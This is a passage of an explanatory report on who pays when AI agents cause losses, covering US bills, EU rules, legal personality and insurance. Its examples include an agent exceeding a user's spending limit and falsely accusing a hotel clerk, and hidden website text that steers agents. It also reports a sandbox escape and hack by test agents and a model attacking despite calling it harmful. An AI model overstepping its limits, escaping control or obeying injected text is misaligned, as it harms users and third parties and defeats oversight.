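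The bill was a response to chatbots and the deaths of teenagers, but if courts read it to cover purely financial harm, it could let the user avoid the economic loss rule. The European directive does not allow this. The user would still need to prove a defect or a broken promise. Failing to enforce a stated spending limit looks like a fairly good example of careless design. A secret preference for certain hotels does not fit any of the four claims as well, unless the provider had promised to be impartial.

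Two more senators, Peter Welch and Angus King, joined as sponsors in March 2026, but in June the bill was still with the Judiciary Committee. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends on January 3, 2027, it will lapse and its supporters would have to reintroduce it. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reported that, around the start of October, senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced AI. Their main concern was cyberattacks by AI agents.

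## Which AI-specific liability rules are proposed, and what would each change?

The AI LEAD Act is one of many proposals to change who pays for these losses. Some would make users pay for whatever their AI agents do, others would shift the cost to providers, and one would require losses to be paid from funds held by the software itself. Choosing between them requires deciding what a liability rule is for.

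### Who can prevent the loss most cheaply?

The theory that a loss should fall on whoever can avoid it most cheaply owes much to *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) by the American law professor Guido Calabresi, who called that party the cheapest cost avoider. Made to bear the loss, that party will take a precaution only if it costs less than the accidents it would prevent. The aim is to minimize the combined cost of accidents and precautions, which usually means tolerating some accidents.

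Suppose an AI agent has a million users, and every year one in 500 of them suffers the $1,500 overspend. These 2,000 mistakes cost $3 million, or $3 a user. Users can catch them all by checking each price before a booking becomes final, which takes $2 worth of each user's time a year. The provider could hire staff to check instead, but that would cost $5 a user. Then the provider's engineers find a way to add a hard spending limit for $1 a user. The total yearly cost depends on who bears the loss:

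| Who bears the overspend | Provider can only hire staff, at $5 a user | Provider can add a hard limit, at $1 a user |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Users check prices: $2 million | Users check prices: $2 million |
| Provider | Provider pays refunds: $3 million | Provider adds the limit: $1 million |

The user should continue to bear the $1,500 loss until the hard limit is available, and the provider should bear it after that. Moving the loss to the provider earlier would cost an extra $1 million, because users who expect refunds stop checking and refunds cost the provider less than staff.

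If everyone knew these figures, the rule might not matter. Users would rather pay $1 more for an AI agent with a hard limit than spend $2 on checking, so the provider would sell them one. The economist Ronald Coase made this argument in general form in 1960. But users don't know how often an AI agent breaks its limits, and the provider has little reason to tell them.

The answer also depends on the mistake. A user who asks for "somewhere nice" could add a price limit in a few seconds, which takes less effort than anything the provider could do except ask the user for one.

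Besides preventing losses, a good rule has to find somebody who can pay for them. The clerk, for example, has lost $6,000 in wages and could not have prevented the false accusation. The rule should also preserve the benefits of delegation. If an AI agent saves a user $20 worth of time a year, a $1 price increase does little harm, but if fear of liability leads the user to spend $25 worth of time checking its work, the agent is not worth using.

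### Making the user pay, careful or not

Under strict liability, the user would owe the clerk $6,000 however careful the user had been. In October 2020, the European Parliament recommended strict liability for operators of high-risk AI systems, up to €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage and certain financial losses. It defined operators as the people or companies that control a system's risks and benefit from its use. Operators of other systems, probably including one that books hotels, could have avoided liability by proving that they were not at fault. The recommendation was not binding, and the European Commission's later proposal, which it withdrew in 2025, relied on fault instead.

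The economist Steven Shavell explained in 1980 that negligence law makes people careful but, unlike strict liability, doesn't make them consider how often to do something risky. Suppose again that false accusations cost strangers an average of 50 cents per public post. A user who takes reasonable care wouldn't pay that 50 cents under negligence law but would under strict liability, which would also remove any advantage in not reading what the software writes.

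Most users can do little to make an AI agent more accurate, and many could not pay a large claim. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, call strict liability for deployers an open legal question. They fear that the size of the exposure will discourage deployers from using AI agents if they have no practical way to manage or insure it. They are promoting a technical system for managing that exposure, so they have an interest in this conclusion. Still, a household that faced an unlimited claim over a hotel booking would have good reason to stop delegating to an agent.

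A legislature could address this by applying strict liability only to businesses. A hotel chain, for example, can negotiate an indemnity from its provider and spread the remaining cost over its guests. But that limit would leave the clerk without the benefit of strict liability, because the AI agent that accused them was working for a consumer. The user would bear the overspend under either version, as they already do.

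### Software that has no intentions

Many legal rules depend on what the defendant knew or intended, and a company might escape them by replacing an employee with a program. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) proposes two remedies. First, courts would presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Second, where the law requires proof that a human acted knowingly or recklessly, the people who design, maintain and use the software would have to take reasonable care. If a human would owe a higher duty, as a financial adviser does, whoever uses software for the same job would owe it too.

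The proposal would make the most difference if the AI agent had accused a senator rather than a clerk. Courts make public figures prove more than carelessness because people who fear lawsuits may keep quiet even when they have something true to say. The US Supreme Court gave a similar reason in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a case about online threats. Ayres and Balkin argue that software has no liberty to protect and cannot be frightened into silence. Under the proposal, the senator would therefore only have to prove that the provider was careless in designing or training the software.

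The proposal compares the model to a defectively designed product, not to a careless journalist. Reasonable design would include choosing training material carefully, filtering out harmful statements, testing the model and updating it as new problems appear. A warning would not excuse a poor design. When several companies build an AI agent, each would be liable for its own part. People who ask a model for damaging material and publish the result would stay under ordinary defamation law. They would have to check the material before publishing it, because it is not yet reasonable to trust what models write about people. The hotel guest asked only for a room, so the clerk's main claim would be against the provider.

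Although the threat of a lawsuit may not deter software, it could lead a provider to block every complaint about a named employee, including a guest's true report of a theft. Ayres and Balkin think a negligence standard is flexible enough to avoid discouraging useful innovation, and a court could treat the loss of true complaints as a reason not to demand a stricter filter. But under that standard the clerk must still prove what a reasonable provider would have done. In most states a private person already has to prove only negligence, so the clerk would gain less than the senator.

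The proposal confirms the existing legal position on the overspend. A person whose AI agent makes a contract could not object that they didn't know what it was doing, so the user would owe the hotel $1,900. The essay has no legal force, but courts could adopt much of it without new legislation.

### A duty to act for the user

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the AI AGENT Act on July 21, 2026. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the bill would require large platforms to admit authorized AI agents on the same terms as their users. In return, the agents' providers would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, and accept duties much like a human agent's. They would have to follow the user's instructions and expectations, avoid self-dealing, protect the user's data, keep auditable records, and take the care of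 an ordinarily prudent person. Users could not waive these duties, so a provider could not remove them in its terms of service.

Such a duty would give the user with the $390 room a legal rule to rely on, because taking a secret commission would count as self-dealing. It would also answer the objection that software cannot be loyal, since the duty would effectively fall on a company. Busch (2026), in *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, suggests similar "loyalty by design" obligations for Europe, along with disclosure of any commercial ties that could influence an AI agent's recommendations.

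Davis Wright Tremaine expects the duties to strain businesses that depend on advertising and user profiles, and to push providers toward subscriptions and flat fees. Some people who now use a free AI agent might lose access to it. That loss matters, but hidden commissions also cost users money, and one $40 overpayment equals two months of a $20 subscription.

The bill is much weaker on the $1,900 suite. Booking it would breach the duty to follow instructions, but the bill does not allocate the loss among the user, the seller, the platform and the provider. Davis Wright Tremaine makes this point with a similar example, in which a request to "book a good hotel in New York" leads to a far more expensive booking than the user expected. The bill also leaves open when an AI agent can bind its user to a contract. The FTC could seek civil penalties, which go to the government, and for breaches of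 its rules it can also ask a court to order refunds, but it is unlikely to do so over one hotel booking. If a recognized body had certified the provider, the FTC would have to rebut a presumption that the provider had complied.

The bill is still in the Senate Commerce Committee and has no legal force. Like the AI LEAD Act, it will lapse on January 3, 2027, unless Congress passes it first.

### AI agents that refuse to break the law

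Liability rules mostly apply after harm has occurred. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose preventing some of that harm by having developers design AI agents that refuse to break the law, even when their users order them to. The law would impose duties directly on the software without giving it any rights. Current models can read statutes in ordinary language, so developers can train them to follow a much wider range of laws than if programmers had to translate statutes into code, as earlier scholars imagined.

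If this worked, the clerk would never need a lawyer, because the AI agent would recognize the accusation as defamation and refuse to post it. Refusal also works when the user wants to break the law and has no money to pay damages. *Agents Aren't Agents* warned about AI agents acting as "henchmen" for such users.

However, a model can learn a rule and still break it. When the UK's AI Security Institute replayed its July 2026 test, the model often described attacking as harmful and then attacked anyway. A model that has invented a theft may also fail to detect that its accusation is false, in which case having learned defamation law would not stop it from making the accusation. And no law forbids booking an expensive suite, so a law-abiding AI agent could still spend $1,900 on one.

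O'Keefe and colleagues can reply that they are mainly concerned with high-stakes settings, such as government, and with core parts of criminal and constitutional law. Their proposal has no rule for who pays when the design fails, and it doesn't need one, because a court could treat a missing safeguard as evidence of careless design. The proposal is not binding, though a government could require it for the AI agents it buys.

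Blycha and colleagues propose a system outside the model that would register each AI agent to an identified person or company, check its actions against machine-readable legal rules while it runs, and let the responsible person revoke its authority. The clerk could then quickly find out whom to sue. But the register would not prove that the responsible person had been careless, and the system still needs testing in practice.

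### A $50 limit on the user's loss

A 1970 law limits credit cardholders' losses from unauthorized use to $50. A legislature could do the same for AI agents. A user who had recorded a $400 spending limit would then lose at most $50 if the agent exceeded it. The bank would refund the rest and recover it from the agent's provider.

In the invented example, the provider would owe $1,450 for each of 2,000 overspends, or $2.90 a user. It would still save money by adding the $1 limit. Users would have some reason to pay attention because they would owe $50 themselves, much like an insurance deductible.

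Experience with cash machines supports putting losses on the company that runs the system. In 2006 the security researchers Ross Anderson and Tyler Moore compared how countries handled disputed withdrawals. American banks had to refund the money unless they could prove the customer wrong, while British banks could usually leave it to the customer to prove that the bank had made a mistake. British banks suffered more fraud, and Anderson and Moore thought this was because the banks had grown careless when they so rarely had to pay for it.

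Users could abuse the refund by recording a $400 limit, telling the AI agent in conversation that $1,900 is fine, staying in the suite and then claiming the difference. Signed mandates would expose some of these claims, and the law could refuse refunds to anyone who had used the room. These safeguards would make the cap fairly safe from abuse, but it would protect only users who had recorded a limit.

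The EU already limits a consumer's loss from unauthorized payments to €50, unless the consumer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. Busch asks whether those rules protect users adequately when an AI agent overspends because of a malfunction or a hidden instruction, and finds little specific guidance in EU consumer law. A cap on users' losses from ordinary overspending by AI agents is so far only an idea. It also wouldn't help the clerk, whose loss is unrelated to the payment.

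### Freeing the user from the booking

The European Law Institute's model rules on digital assistants would protect the user at an earlier stage, by limiting when the booking counts as the user's own act. *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants* (2025) records their formal adoption on April 15, 2025. The 25 articles cover the consumer's contract with the assistant's provider and the contracts the assistant makes with businesses such as hotels.

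Their main provisions are in the European Law Institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025):

- **Article 6** requires the provider to let consumers confirm or object to what the assistant proposes, or to switch it off entirely.
- **Article 12** deals with conflicts of interest, such as a hotel's commission.
- **Article 15** requires the provider to warn users when it learns of a problematic trading partner.
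- **Article 22** limits attribution to the consumer when the assistant departs from what people could reasonably expect.

A user who wrote "at most $400" would have a strong argument under Article 22 that the $1,900 booking should not be attributed to them. UNCITRAL's Model Law gives a similar defense, but only if the hotel knew or should have known that the booking was unexpected. The European Law Institute describes Article 22 as depending only on reasonable expectations, which is more generous to the user.

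It is less favorable to the hotel, which did nothing wrong and could not see the limit. Sophia Tang, a law professor at Wuhan University, raised this concern about fairness to traders when the institute presented the rules. By Calabresi's standard, the hotel is a poor choice to bear the loss, because it cannot repair the guest's software. The rules also contain a chapter on providers' liability to third parties, and participants at the event discussed providers as the "best risk avoiders". If the hotel can pass the loss to the provider, a sensible party ends up bearing it, though after two disputes instead of one.

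Tang also thought some duties might burden providers too heavily and discourage innovation. Dirk Staudenmayer of the European Commission, speaking at the same event, praised the rules but warned that some went too far. The institute can reply that it scaled the obligations to the size of the business. Even a small provider should at least be able to implement a hard spending limit.

The European Law Institute's model rules are non-binding and intended to inspire legislators. Its follow-up project with UNCITRAL, *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants*, runs until March 2027 and should produce terms that bind businesses and consumers who include them in their contracts.

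### Europe's plan for shopping agents

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), which the Commission proposed on November 11, goes further toward actual law. It would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. Articles 26 and 27 would regulate software that makes contracts for consumers. As Dolejš explains in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, the consumer would have to choose one of three settings when first using such software:

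1. The consumer confirms every contract.
2. The consumer confirms only certain contracts, based on criteria such as a maximum price.
3. The software makes contracts without asking.

The provider would have to confirm the choice in a form the consumer can keep, and let the consumer change it at any time. Before asking for approval, the software would have to show basic information, including the price and the seller's identity. The definition is broad enough to include simple shopping tools that follow fixed rules.

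With a €400 threshold, the AI agent would have to ask before booking a €1,900 suite. That is close to the hard limit in the invented example. If the agent booked without asking, the record of the user's choice would be useful evidence. A user who chose the third setting would find it harder to complain about the price.

The proposal mainly covers how companies design and sell the software, so national law would still largely decide who bears the €1,500 if a setting failed. Any breach of the Act's new digital fairness obligations would automatically count as an unfair practice, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). If those obligations include the rules on AI agents, a consumer could probably claim compensation from a provider whose software ignored the threshold. In some cases the Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

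The European Parliament and the member states' governments have not yet taken positions on the proposal. It would apply 12 months after entering into force, so it would not bind anyone before late 2027.

The negotiations could also close a gap in existing EU law. A consumer who orders online must explicitly acknowledge that the order means paying, usually by clicking a clearly labeled button. Busch notes that nobody knows whether an AI agent can give this acknowledgement for the consumer. If the seller fails to follow the rule, the consumer is not bound, and in 2022 the EU's Court of Justice applied the rule to a hotel room booked through Booking.com. A user might therefore argue that no contract exists because software clicked the button. The hotel would answer that it labeled the button correctly, and it would probably win. Some AI agents send orders straight to the seller's computer, so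 there is no button to click. Busch suggests that lawmakers could require equivalents for software, such as a way for an AI agent to send a withdrawal notice directly.

### Singapore's voluntary framework

Singapore published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* on January 22, 2026. In *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, Raji and Bashir (2026) wrote that they believed it was the only formal framework devoted to agentic systems at the time. The framework defines these systems by their ability to plan over several steps toward a goal, but notes that there is no agreed definition of an agent.

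The framework advises organizations to limit what an AI agent can access, decide which actions need a person's approval, test the software and tell its users what it can do. It is voluntary and doesn't divide losses between the parties, but it could still influence a lawsuit. Because courts have no professional code for AI agents, the clerk's lawyer could use the framework to argue that a reasonable company would have required approval before its software accused anyone. The argument would be most persuasive against a company in Singapore, and much less so against a tourist who had never heard of the framework.

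### Software with money of its own

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider a special legal status for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, which would become "electronic persons" and have to make good any damage they caused. In the hotel booking example, the AI agent would have its own fund, and the user, the hotel and the clerk could claim against it without having to work out which company in the chain had made the mistake.

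In 2018, more than 150 specialists in AI, law and ethics objected to legal personality for robots in an open letter to the European Commission. They called it inappropriate and thought the proposal overestimated what robots could do. Another common objection is that manufacturers could avoid liability by having the robot held liable instead, leaving victims with only whatever the robot owned. The Parliament's resolution was not binding, and Parliament rejected the idea in its 2020 recommendation on liability.

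Supporters can reply that companies also have limited assets and that the law could require a minimum fund, but users or providers would have to supply the money. If each of a million agents had to hold $5,000, they would have to set aside $5 billion to cover $3 million of overspending a year, and $5,000 would not even cover the clerk's lost wages. A single fund for all the agents would be cheaper, but it would amount to strict liability for the provider with a limit on what victims can collect. The law would also have to decide whether the "person" was the model, one user's copy of it or a single session.

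Shruti Rajagopalan, excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), argues that legal personality is neither necessary nor sufficient, and that the real task is enforcement. She says the law has treated some nonhuman things as persons for two thousand years, including corporations, Hindu idols and rivers. Each acts through human officeholders whom courts can find, question, punish and replace, but an AI agent acts by itself and may have no identifiable human in that role. Gervais and Nay reach a similar conclusion in *The Phantom Agent* (2026). They think courts can achieve the practical aims of personality by attributing the software's conduct to people and companies, and they offer factors for deciding when to treat that conduct as intentional.

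The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, returned to the subject in a July 2025 discussion paper on AI and the law. The Commission was concerned about liability gaps, where an AI system causes harm but no person or company is liable, and it included legal personality for AI systems as a potentially radical response. The paper makes no recommendations and is not binding. The clerk's case is a good example of such a gap, but the clerk needs a defendant with money, and making the provider liable would supply one more directly than giving the AI system legal personality.

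### The case for leaving it to the courts

Some lawyers would rather have no special rules for AI. In 1996 the American judge Frank Easterbrook compared internet law to a "law of the horse". He argued that many cases involve horses, but lawyers understand them better by studying general contract and tort law. The same may be true of AI agents. Courts have already applied contract law to trading programs and negligence law to Air Canada's chatbot without a new statute.

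Negligence law may also cope better with unpredictable software than it first appears. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* rejects the argument that developers could not have foreseen an injury because their AI agent caused it in a novel or obscure way, since accepting it would put responsibility in the wrong place. Negligence law has long required only that the general kind of harm be foreseeable, which supports this view. In *Hughes v. Lord Advocate* (1963), workers left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole in Edinburgh, and a boy was burned when one exploded. Britain's highest court held the workers' employer liable because burns were foreseeable, even though nobody could have expected the explosion.

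Courts can also change their minds as the technology improves. Ayres and Balkin expect that users may one day reasonably trust certain models without checking what they write. A judge could take that into account in the next case, whereas a statute that required checking might stay in force for decades. In the invented example, one engineering improvement was enough to change who should bear the $1,500. If Europe had adopted the European Parliament's 2017 proposal on electronic persons, it might now have a law that few people want.

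California's lawsuit against OpenAI is already a large test of existing law. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. About 700 agents carried out the attack, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. Blycha and colleagues report that California sued on November 16, alleging that OpenAI had endangered the public by testing such models without adequate safeguards and had made misleading statements about safety.

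But the law can develop gradually only if cases reach a court that publishes its reasons. A state can afford to sue over a major cyberattack, but a user who has lost $1,500 will probably go to arbitration or a small claims court, or give up, and none of these creates a precedent. Some obstacles are also written rules that judges cannot simply replace. A court can decide whether a hidden line of text makes a payment unauthorized, but it cannot invent a $50 cap on liability for ordinary overspending. Busch adds that consumers need clear liability rules before they will trust AI agents with their decisions, and waiting for judgments could take years.

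### The same booking under each rule

Suppose the user wrote "at most $400", the hotel knew nothing of the limit, and the user is an ordinary consumer who took reasonable care. The overspend and the clerk's claim would then fall as follows:

| Rule | Who pays for the overspend? | Who pays the clerk? |
|---|---|---|
| Existing American law | User | The provider if it was careless, otherwise probably nobody |
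| Strict liability for all users | User | User |
| Strict liability for businesses that use AI agents | User | Same as existing law |
| Ayres and Balkin's objective standards | User | The provider if its design was unreasonable |
| AI AGENT Act | User, unless the FTC obtains a refund | Same as existing law |
| AI agents designed to follow the law | User | Same as existing law, if the AI agent posts the accusation anyway |
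| $50 cap on losses above a recorded limit | Provider, except for the first $50 | Same as existing law |
| European Law Institute's model rules | Hotel at first, possibly the provider in the end | Possibly the provider |
| Digital Fairness Act | Unsettled, but probably the provider if its software skipped a required confirmation | National law decides |
| Singapore's framework | Existing law decides | Existing law decides |
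| Legal personality | The AI agent's fund, until it runs out | The AI agent's fund, until it runs out |

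## Does ordinary insurance cover what an AI agent does?

Whoever owes the $1,500 overspend or the clerk's $6,000 can try to recover the money from an insurer. This rarely works for the overspend, because most personal and business policies cover injuries, damaged property and claims made by other people. The clerk's claim is more likely to be covered, but some insurers are adding exclusions that would rule it out.

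### How a liability policy decides a claim

American businesses usually buy commercial general liability insurance. Most insurers build it on a standard form from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. Suppose the user is a small company whose AI agent accused the clerk while booking a room for an employee. When the clerk sues, the insurer asks roughly four questions:

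1. **Is the claim for damages that the company could legally owe?** A policy published by the City of Everett, in Washington state, contains the usual promise to pay "those sums that the insured becomes legally obligated to pay as damages".
2. **Does the policy cover this kind of harm?** Coverage A is for bodily injury and property damage. Coverage B is for "personal and advertising injury", a list of wrongs that includes libel and slander.
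3. **Did the harm come about in the right way?** Coverage A requires an "occurrence", which means an accident, as Argo Group's *Ascend With Argo The CG 00 01 Form Decoded* (2020) explains. Coverage B only requires that one of the listed wrongs arose from the company's business.
4. **Does an exclusion apply?** Coverage B excludes, for example, false statements that the company published knowing they were false.

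If nobody at the company knew about the review, the clerk's claim probably falls within Coverage B.

The insurer also has a duty to defend, which means it must pay for a lawyer if the lawsuit describes something the policy might cover, even if the claim turns out to be baseless. This could be worth more to the company than the promise to pay damages, because a careful user probably owes the clerk nothing but could easily spend more than $6,000 proving that in court. But IRMI, an insurance publisher, describes a 2024 ruling that insurers did not have to defend the supermarket chain Publix in lawsuits over opioids, because the damages claimed were too remote from anyone's bodily injury.

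It is less obvious whether an AI agent's choice can be an accident. Suppose the company's agent orders a visitor lunch with peanut sauce, despite a note about the visitor's peanut allergy. The software chose the dish, but most courts ask whether the policyholder intended or expected the harm, and the company did neither.

Providers have more reason to worry about coverage. On February 27, 2026, a Delaware judge ruled in *Hartford v. Instagram* that insurers did not have to defend Meta against thousands of lawsuits over harm to children, because the lawsuits described deliberate acts rather than accidents (Insurance Journal, *Meta Loses Insurance for Defense in Major Social Media Addiction Litigation*, 2026). An insurer could argue that a provider that leaves out a confirmation step also acts deliberately.

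Barnes & Thornburg questions why courts should treat intentional software design differently from the design of any other product. The objection is fair, because carmakers design brakes deliberately and insurers still defend the carmakers when those brakes fail. The allegations against Meta were also unusually serious. The plaintiffs claimed that it had purposefully exploited children's psychological vulnerabilities (Malone and O'Neill, 2026, *Meta Coverage Ruling Could Erode Broad Duty To Defend*). A provider that had merely misjudged how much supervision its agent needed could argue that its case was different.

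### Cover that nobody priced

The standard general liability form doesn't mention AI, so it treats a false accusation by an AI agent much like one by an employee. This is called silent cover. The policy neither promises to pay for AI losses nor excludes them, so coverage depends on its general wording. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, compares this to the "silent cyber" problem of twenty years ago, when insurers found that ordinary policies were covering hacking losses the insurers had never priced.

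Silent cover can be very expensive for insurers. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, the drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under its property policies. Its insurers cited a war exclusion, but a New Jersey appeals court ruled against them in 2023. The case gives insurers good reason to want exclusions that name the risk.

Evan Greenberg, the chief executive of the insurer Chubb, described AI liability as "not contemplated in casualty underwriting to date" (Hemenway, 2026, *Chubb CEO Greenberg*), meaning that insurers have set their premiums without considering it. Insurers also fear that one mistake will produce many claims. Lyons gives the example of an AI inspection system that approves a whole run of defective products before anyone notices.

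Nick Studer, who runs the risk business of the insurance broker Marsh, thinks it will often be impossible to separate AI from the other causes of a loss, so exclusions would leave businesses with disputes and gaps in cover. Marsh's chief executive, John Doyle, said there had been very few claims so far (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). That weakens the case for excluding AI altogether, but it also gives insurers little to base a price on.

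### What a household's policies pay for

A typical home insurance policy protects the household's belongings and covers its liability to other people. The $1,500 overspend fits neither part. The user has lost money, but not to fire or theft, and nobody is claiming it from the user. If the user stopped the payment and the hotel sued for the price, the liability cover still wouldn't apply, because the hotel would be claiming an unpaid bill rather than damages for an injury or broken property.

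ISO's standard homeowners form pays up to $500 for theft or unauthorized use of a payment card. It excludes use by a person the policyholder entrusted with the card, so the user would face much the same obstacle as under Regulation E. Even a successful claim would cover at most a third of the overspend.

Travel insurance is slightly more promising. Ordinary policies cover cancellation only for listed reasons, such as illness, and a mistake by an AI agent is unlikely to be one. Some insurers sell an option to cancel for any reason, which typically refunds 50% to 75% of the cost. On a $1,900 suite, that would be $950 to $1,425, minus the price of the insurance. Travelers usually have to buy this option within a few weeks of their first payment, so it mainly helps people who already thought they might change their minds.

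The basic liability cover in the user's home policy is for bodily injury and property damage, so it doesn't cover the clerk's claim for a damaged reputation. But many insurers offer an optional extension for "personal injury", which here means wrongs such as defamation and false arrest. Many umbrella policies, which add liability cover on top of home and car policies, also cover these wrongs.

With this extension, the insurer would probably have to defend the hotel guest and, if a court found the guest careless, pay the clerk. The extension usually excludes statements that the policyholder knew were false. The guest knew nothing when the review appeared, but if the guest left it online after hearing from the clerk's lawyer, the insurer could argue that this exclusion applies. The extension also normally excludes business activities, so someone who uses an AI agent to run a small online shop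 might have no cover for what the agent writes about a customer.

This cover may shrink as well. *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, an article by the Big "I", an association of insurance agents, reports that homeowners forms in some states now exclude personal injury from AI-generated content. So far, however, insurers have concentrated on businesses. The filings described in the article, from January to late April 2026, included 178 exclusions of all kinds for homeowners insurance and 5,498 for commercial umbrella and excess policies.

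### What a company's policies pay for

A company often holds several policies, each for a different kind of loss. They could cover the five kinds of unintended action as follows:

| Policy | Unintended actions it might cover | Clause most likely to cause a dispute |
|---|---|---|
| General liability | False statements, and harmful means that injure people or damage property | The definition of "property damage", or an AI exclusion |
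| Professional or technology errors and omissions | Unwanted choices, broken limits, false statements and harmful means, if a client loses money | Whether the AI agent's work was part of the insured service |
| Cyber | Manipulation by an outsider's text | Whether anyone gained "unauthorized" access |
| Crime | Manipulation that sends money to a thief | Whether computer fraud caused the loss "directly" |
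| Directors' and officers' | Any of the five, if investors blame the managers | An AI exclusion |

**General liability insurance** leaves out much of what AI agents do wrong. If a company's agent reserves twenty rooms and the hotel turns guests away, the hotel will claim its lost income. The standard form defines property damage to include loss of use of undamaged property, so the company might argue that the hotel lost the use of its rooms. The insurer would answer that the hotel lost revenue, and would cite an exclusion for undamaged property that is out of use because of a broken contract. The insurer would probably win. The form also does not treat electronic data as tangible property, so if the agent deletes a customer's files, that does not count as property damage.

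The provider may have no general liability cover for the clerk's claim even if its policy does not mention AI, because Coverage B excludes defamation by companies whose business is internet search, access, content or services. Coverage B also excludes liability that a company has only because it agreed to take it on. A travel company that promised to indemnify its AI provider could therefore be covered if the clerk sues it directly, but not if the provider seeks reimbursement under that promise.

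**Errors and omissions insurance** is the most useful policy for overspending because it pays for clients' financial losses. If a travel company books the $1,900 suite for a customer who set a $400 limit, this insurance is meant to cover the customer's $1,500 claim. A company that provides AI agents would need the technology version. The insurer might dispute whether an automated booking counts as the travel company's professional service, or rely on an exclusion for guarantees if the company had promised never to exceed a limit. The policy would not cover overspending on a room for the company's own employee.

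Some insurers now refuse to cover liability for what AI systems produce, according to *The End of 'Silent AI'?*, an analysis by the law firm Fenwick. Others add clauses that expressly cover certain AI errors. Fenwick warns that such a clause can narrow the policy if it protects only against the errors it lists.

Fenwick considers **cyber insurance** the most stable source of cover for now, because many insurers treat AI as a new way of committing familiar attacks. Maschke, Nelson and Simek's *Artificial Intelligence Exclusions Are Creeping into Insurance* likewise does not yet treat cyber policies as the main problem. But these policies often pay only if there was unauthorized access. A person who hides instructions on a travel site has not broken into anything, and an AI agent that follows them uses access the company gave it. The company has a much stronger claim if the instructions cause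 the agent to leak customers' passwords, because that is plainly a breach.

**Crime insurance** covers theft of money, including some computer fraud, but not mistakes where nothing was stolen. American courts have disagreed about how directly a computer must be involved. In *Apache v. Great American* (2016), an oil company paid invoices into a criminal's account after receiving a fraudulent email. A federal appeals court ruled that the loss wasn't covered because the email was only incidental to the payments. In *Medidata v. Federal Insurance* (2018), another appeals court ruled the opposite way for a company that wired $4.8 million after criminals made their emails look like its president's. Hidden text that steers an AI agent seems closer to *Medidata*, because the criminal manipulates the software itself. But if the company receives a genuine hotel suite for its $1,900, the insurer can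 argue that nothing was stolen.

**Directors' and officers' insurance** could pay to defend managers if investors claim that the managers gave AI agents too much freedom or exaggerated how well the agents worked. It would not pay for the suite or the clerk's wages. Claims like those in *Mobley v. Workday* usually fall under a separate employment practices policy.

Fenwick points out that cover generally depends on how the claimant describes the claim, not on the technology involved. The clerk's lawyer therefore has a practical reason to plead defamation as well as negligence, because a defamation claim is more likely to bring in an insurer that can pay.

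*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a table that compares 14 AI risks with eight kinds of corporate insurance. Of the 112 combinations, 13 have cover available, nine have limited cover and 90 have none. These figures make the gap look larger than it is, because each kind of insurance is meant to cover only certain risks. A company can be well insured even if most of its policies exclude any given risk, but it is exposed if none of them covers a loss, such as an overspend on its own travel.

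### Three standard exclusions

ISO published six standard exclusions for generative AI in July 2025, according to Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*. The three for general liability insurance date from January 2026. They are endorsements, meaning extra pages that change the main policy, and insurers can choose whether to use them. PropertyCasualty360 (2025) reprints all three:

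| Endorsement | What it removes if generative AI is involved | Clerk's defamation claim | Visitor's allergic reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Coverage A and Coverage B | No cover | No cover |
| CG 40 48 | Coverage B only | No cover | Cover remains |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under separate insurance for products and completed work | Outside this insurance anyway | No cover for a provider that the visitor sues over a defective product |

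None of the three affects the $1,500 overspend, which general liability insurance didn't cover in the first place.

All three exclusions define generative AI as "a machine-based learning system or model that is trained on data" and can create content or responses, such as text or code. Verisk based this definition on ones from government bodies and insurance regulators, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* from Big "I".

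An AI agent built on a language model almost certainly fits this definition, because the test is what the system can do, regardless of what it was doing when the harm occurred. An insurer can therefore apply the exclusion to an agent that only clicked a button, although most people would not call a click "content". Some insurers avoid that argument by writing their own definitions that explicitly mention autonomous agents.

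### How much AI is enough?

The exclusions apply to harm "arising out of" generative AI, and courts often read those words broadly. In *Taurus Holdings v. United States Fidelity and Guaranty* (2005), cities had sued a gun maker over the costs of shootings. The gun maker's insurance excluded injuries "arising out of" its products. The Florida Supreme Court held that the insurers had no duty to defend, because the injuries needed some connection to the guns but the guns did not have to be the direct legal cause. Courts in some other states ask whether the harm would have happened without the excluded thing.

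The AI agent wrote the accusation against the clerk, so the exclusion would apply under either test. If an employee had written the accusation and asked a chatbot to correct the spelling, the exclusion would not apply under the second test, because the employee would have posted it anyway. The insurer could at least argue that there was a connection under the Florida test. Gallagher's *What construction companies should know*, an insurance broker's alert, warns that the wording may apply even if AI was only one factor in a loss. Rosanes describes a contractor who uses AI for a single estimate and then faces a claim over the whole project.

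Policyholders can answer with *State Farm v. Partridge* (1973). A man who had filed down the trigger of his pistol drove off the road while hunting rabbits. The truck hit a bump, and the pistol fired and injured a passenger. His home insurance excluded injuries arising out of the use of a vehicle, but the California Supreme Court held that the insurer had to pay because the altered trigger was a cause independent of the driving.

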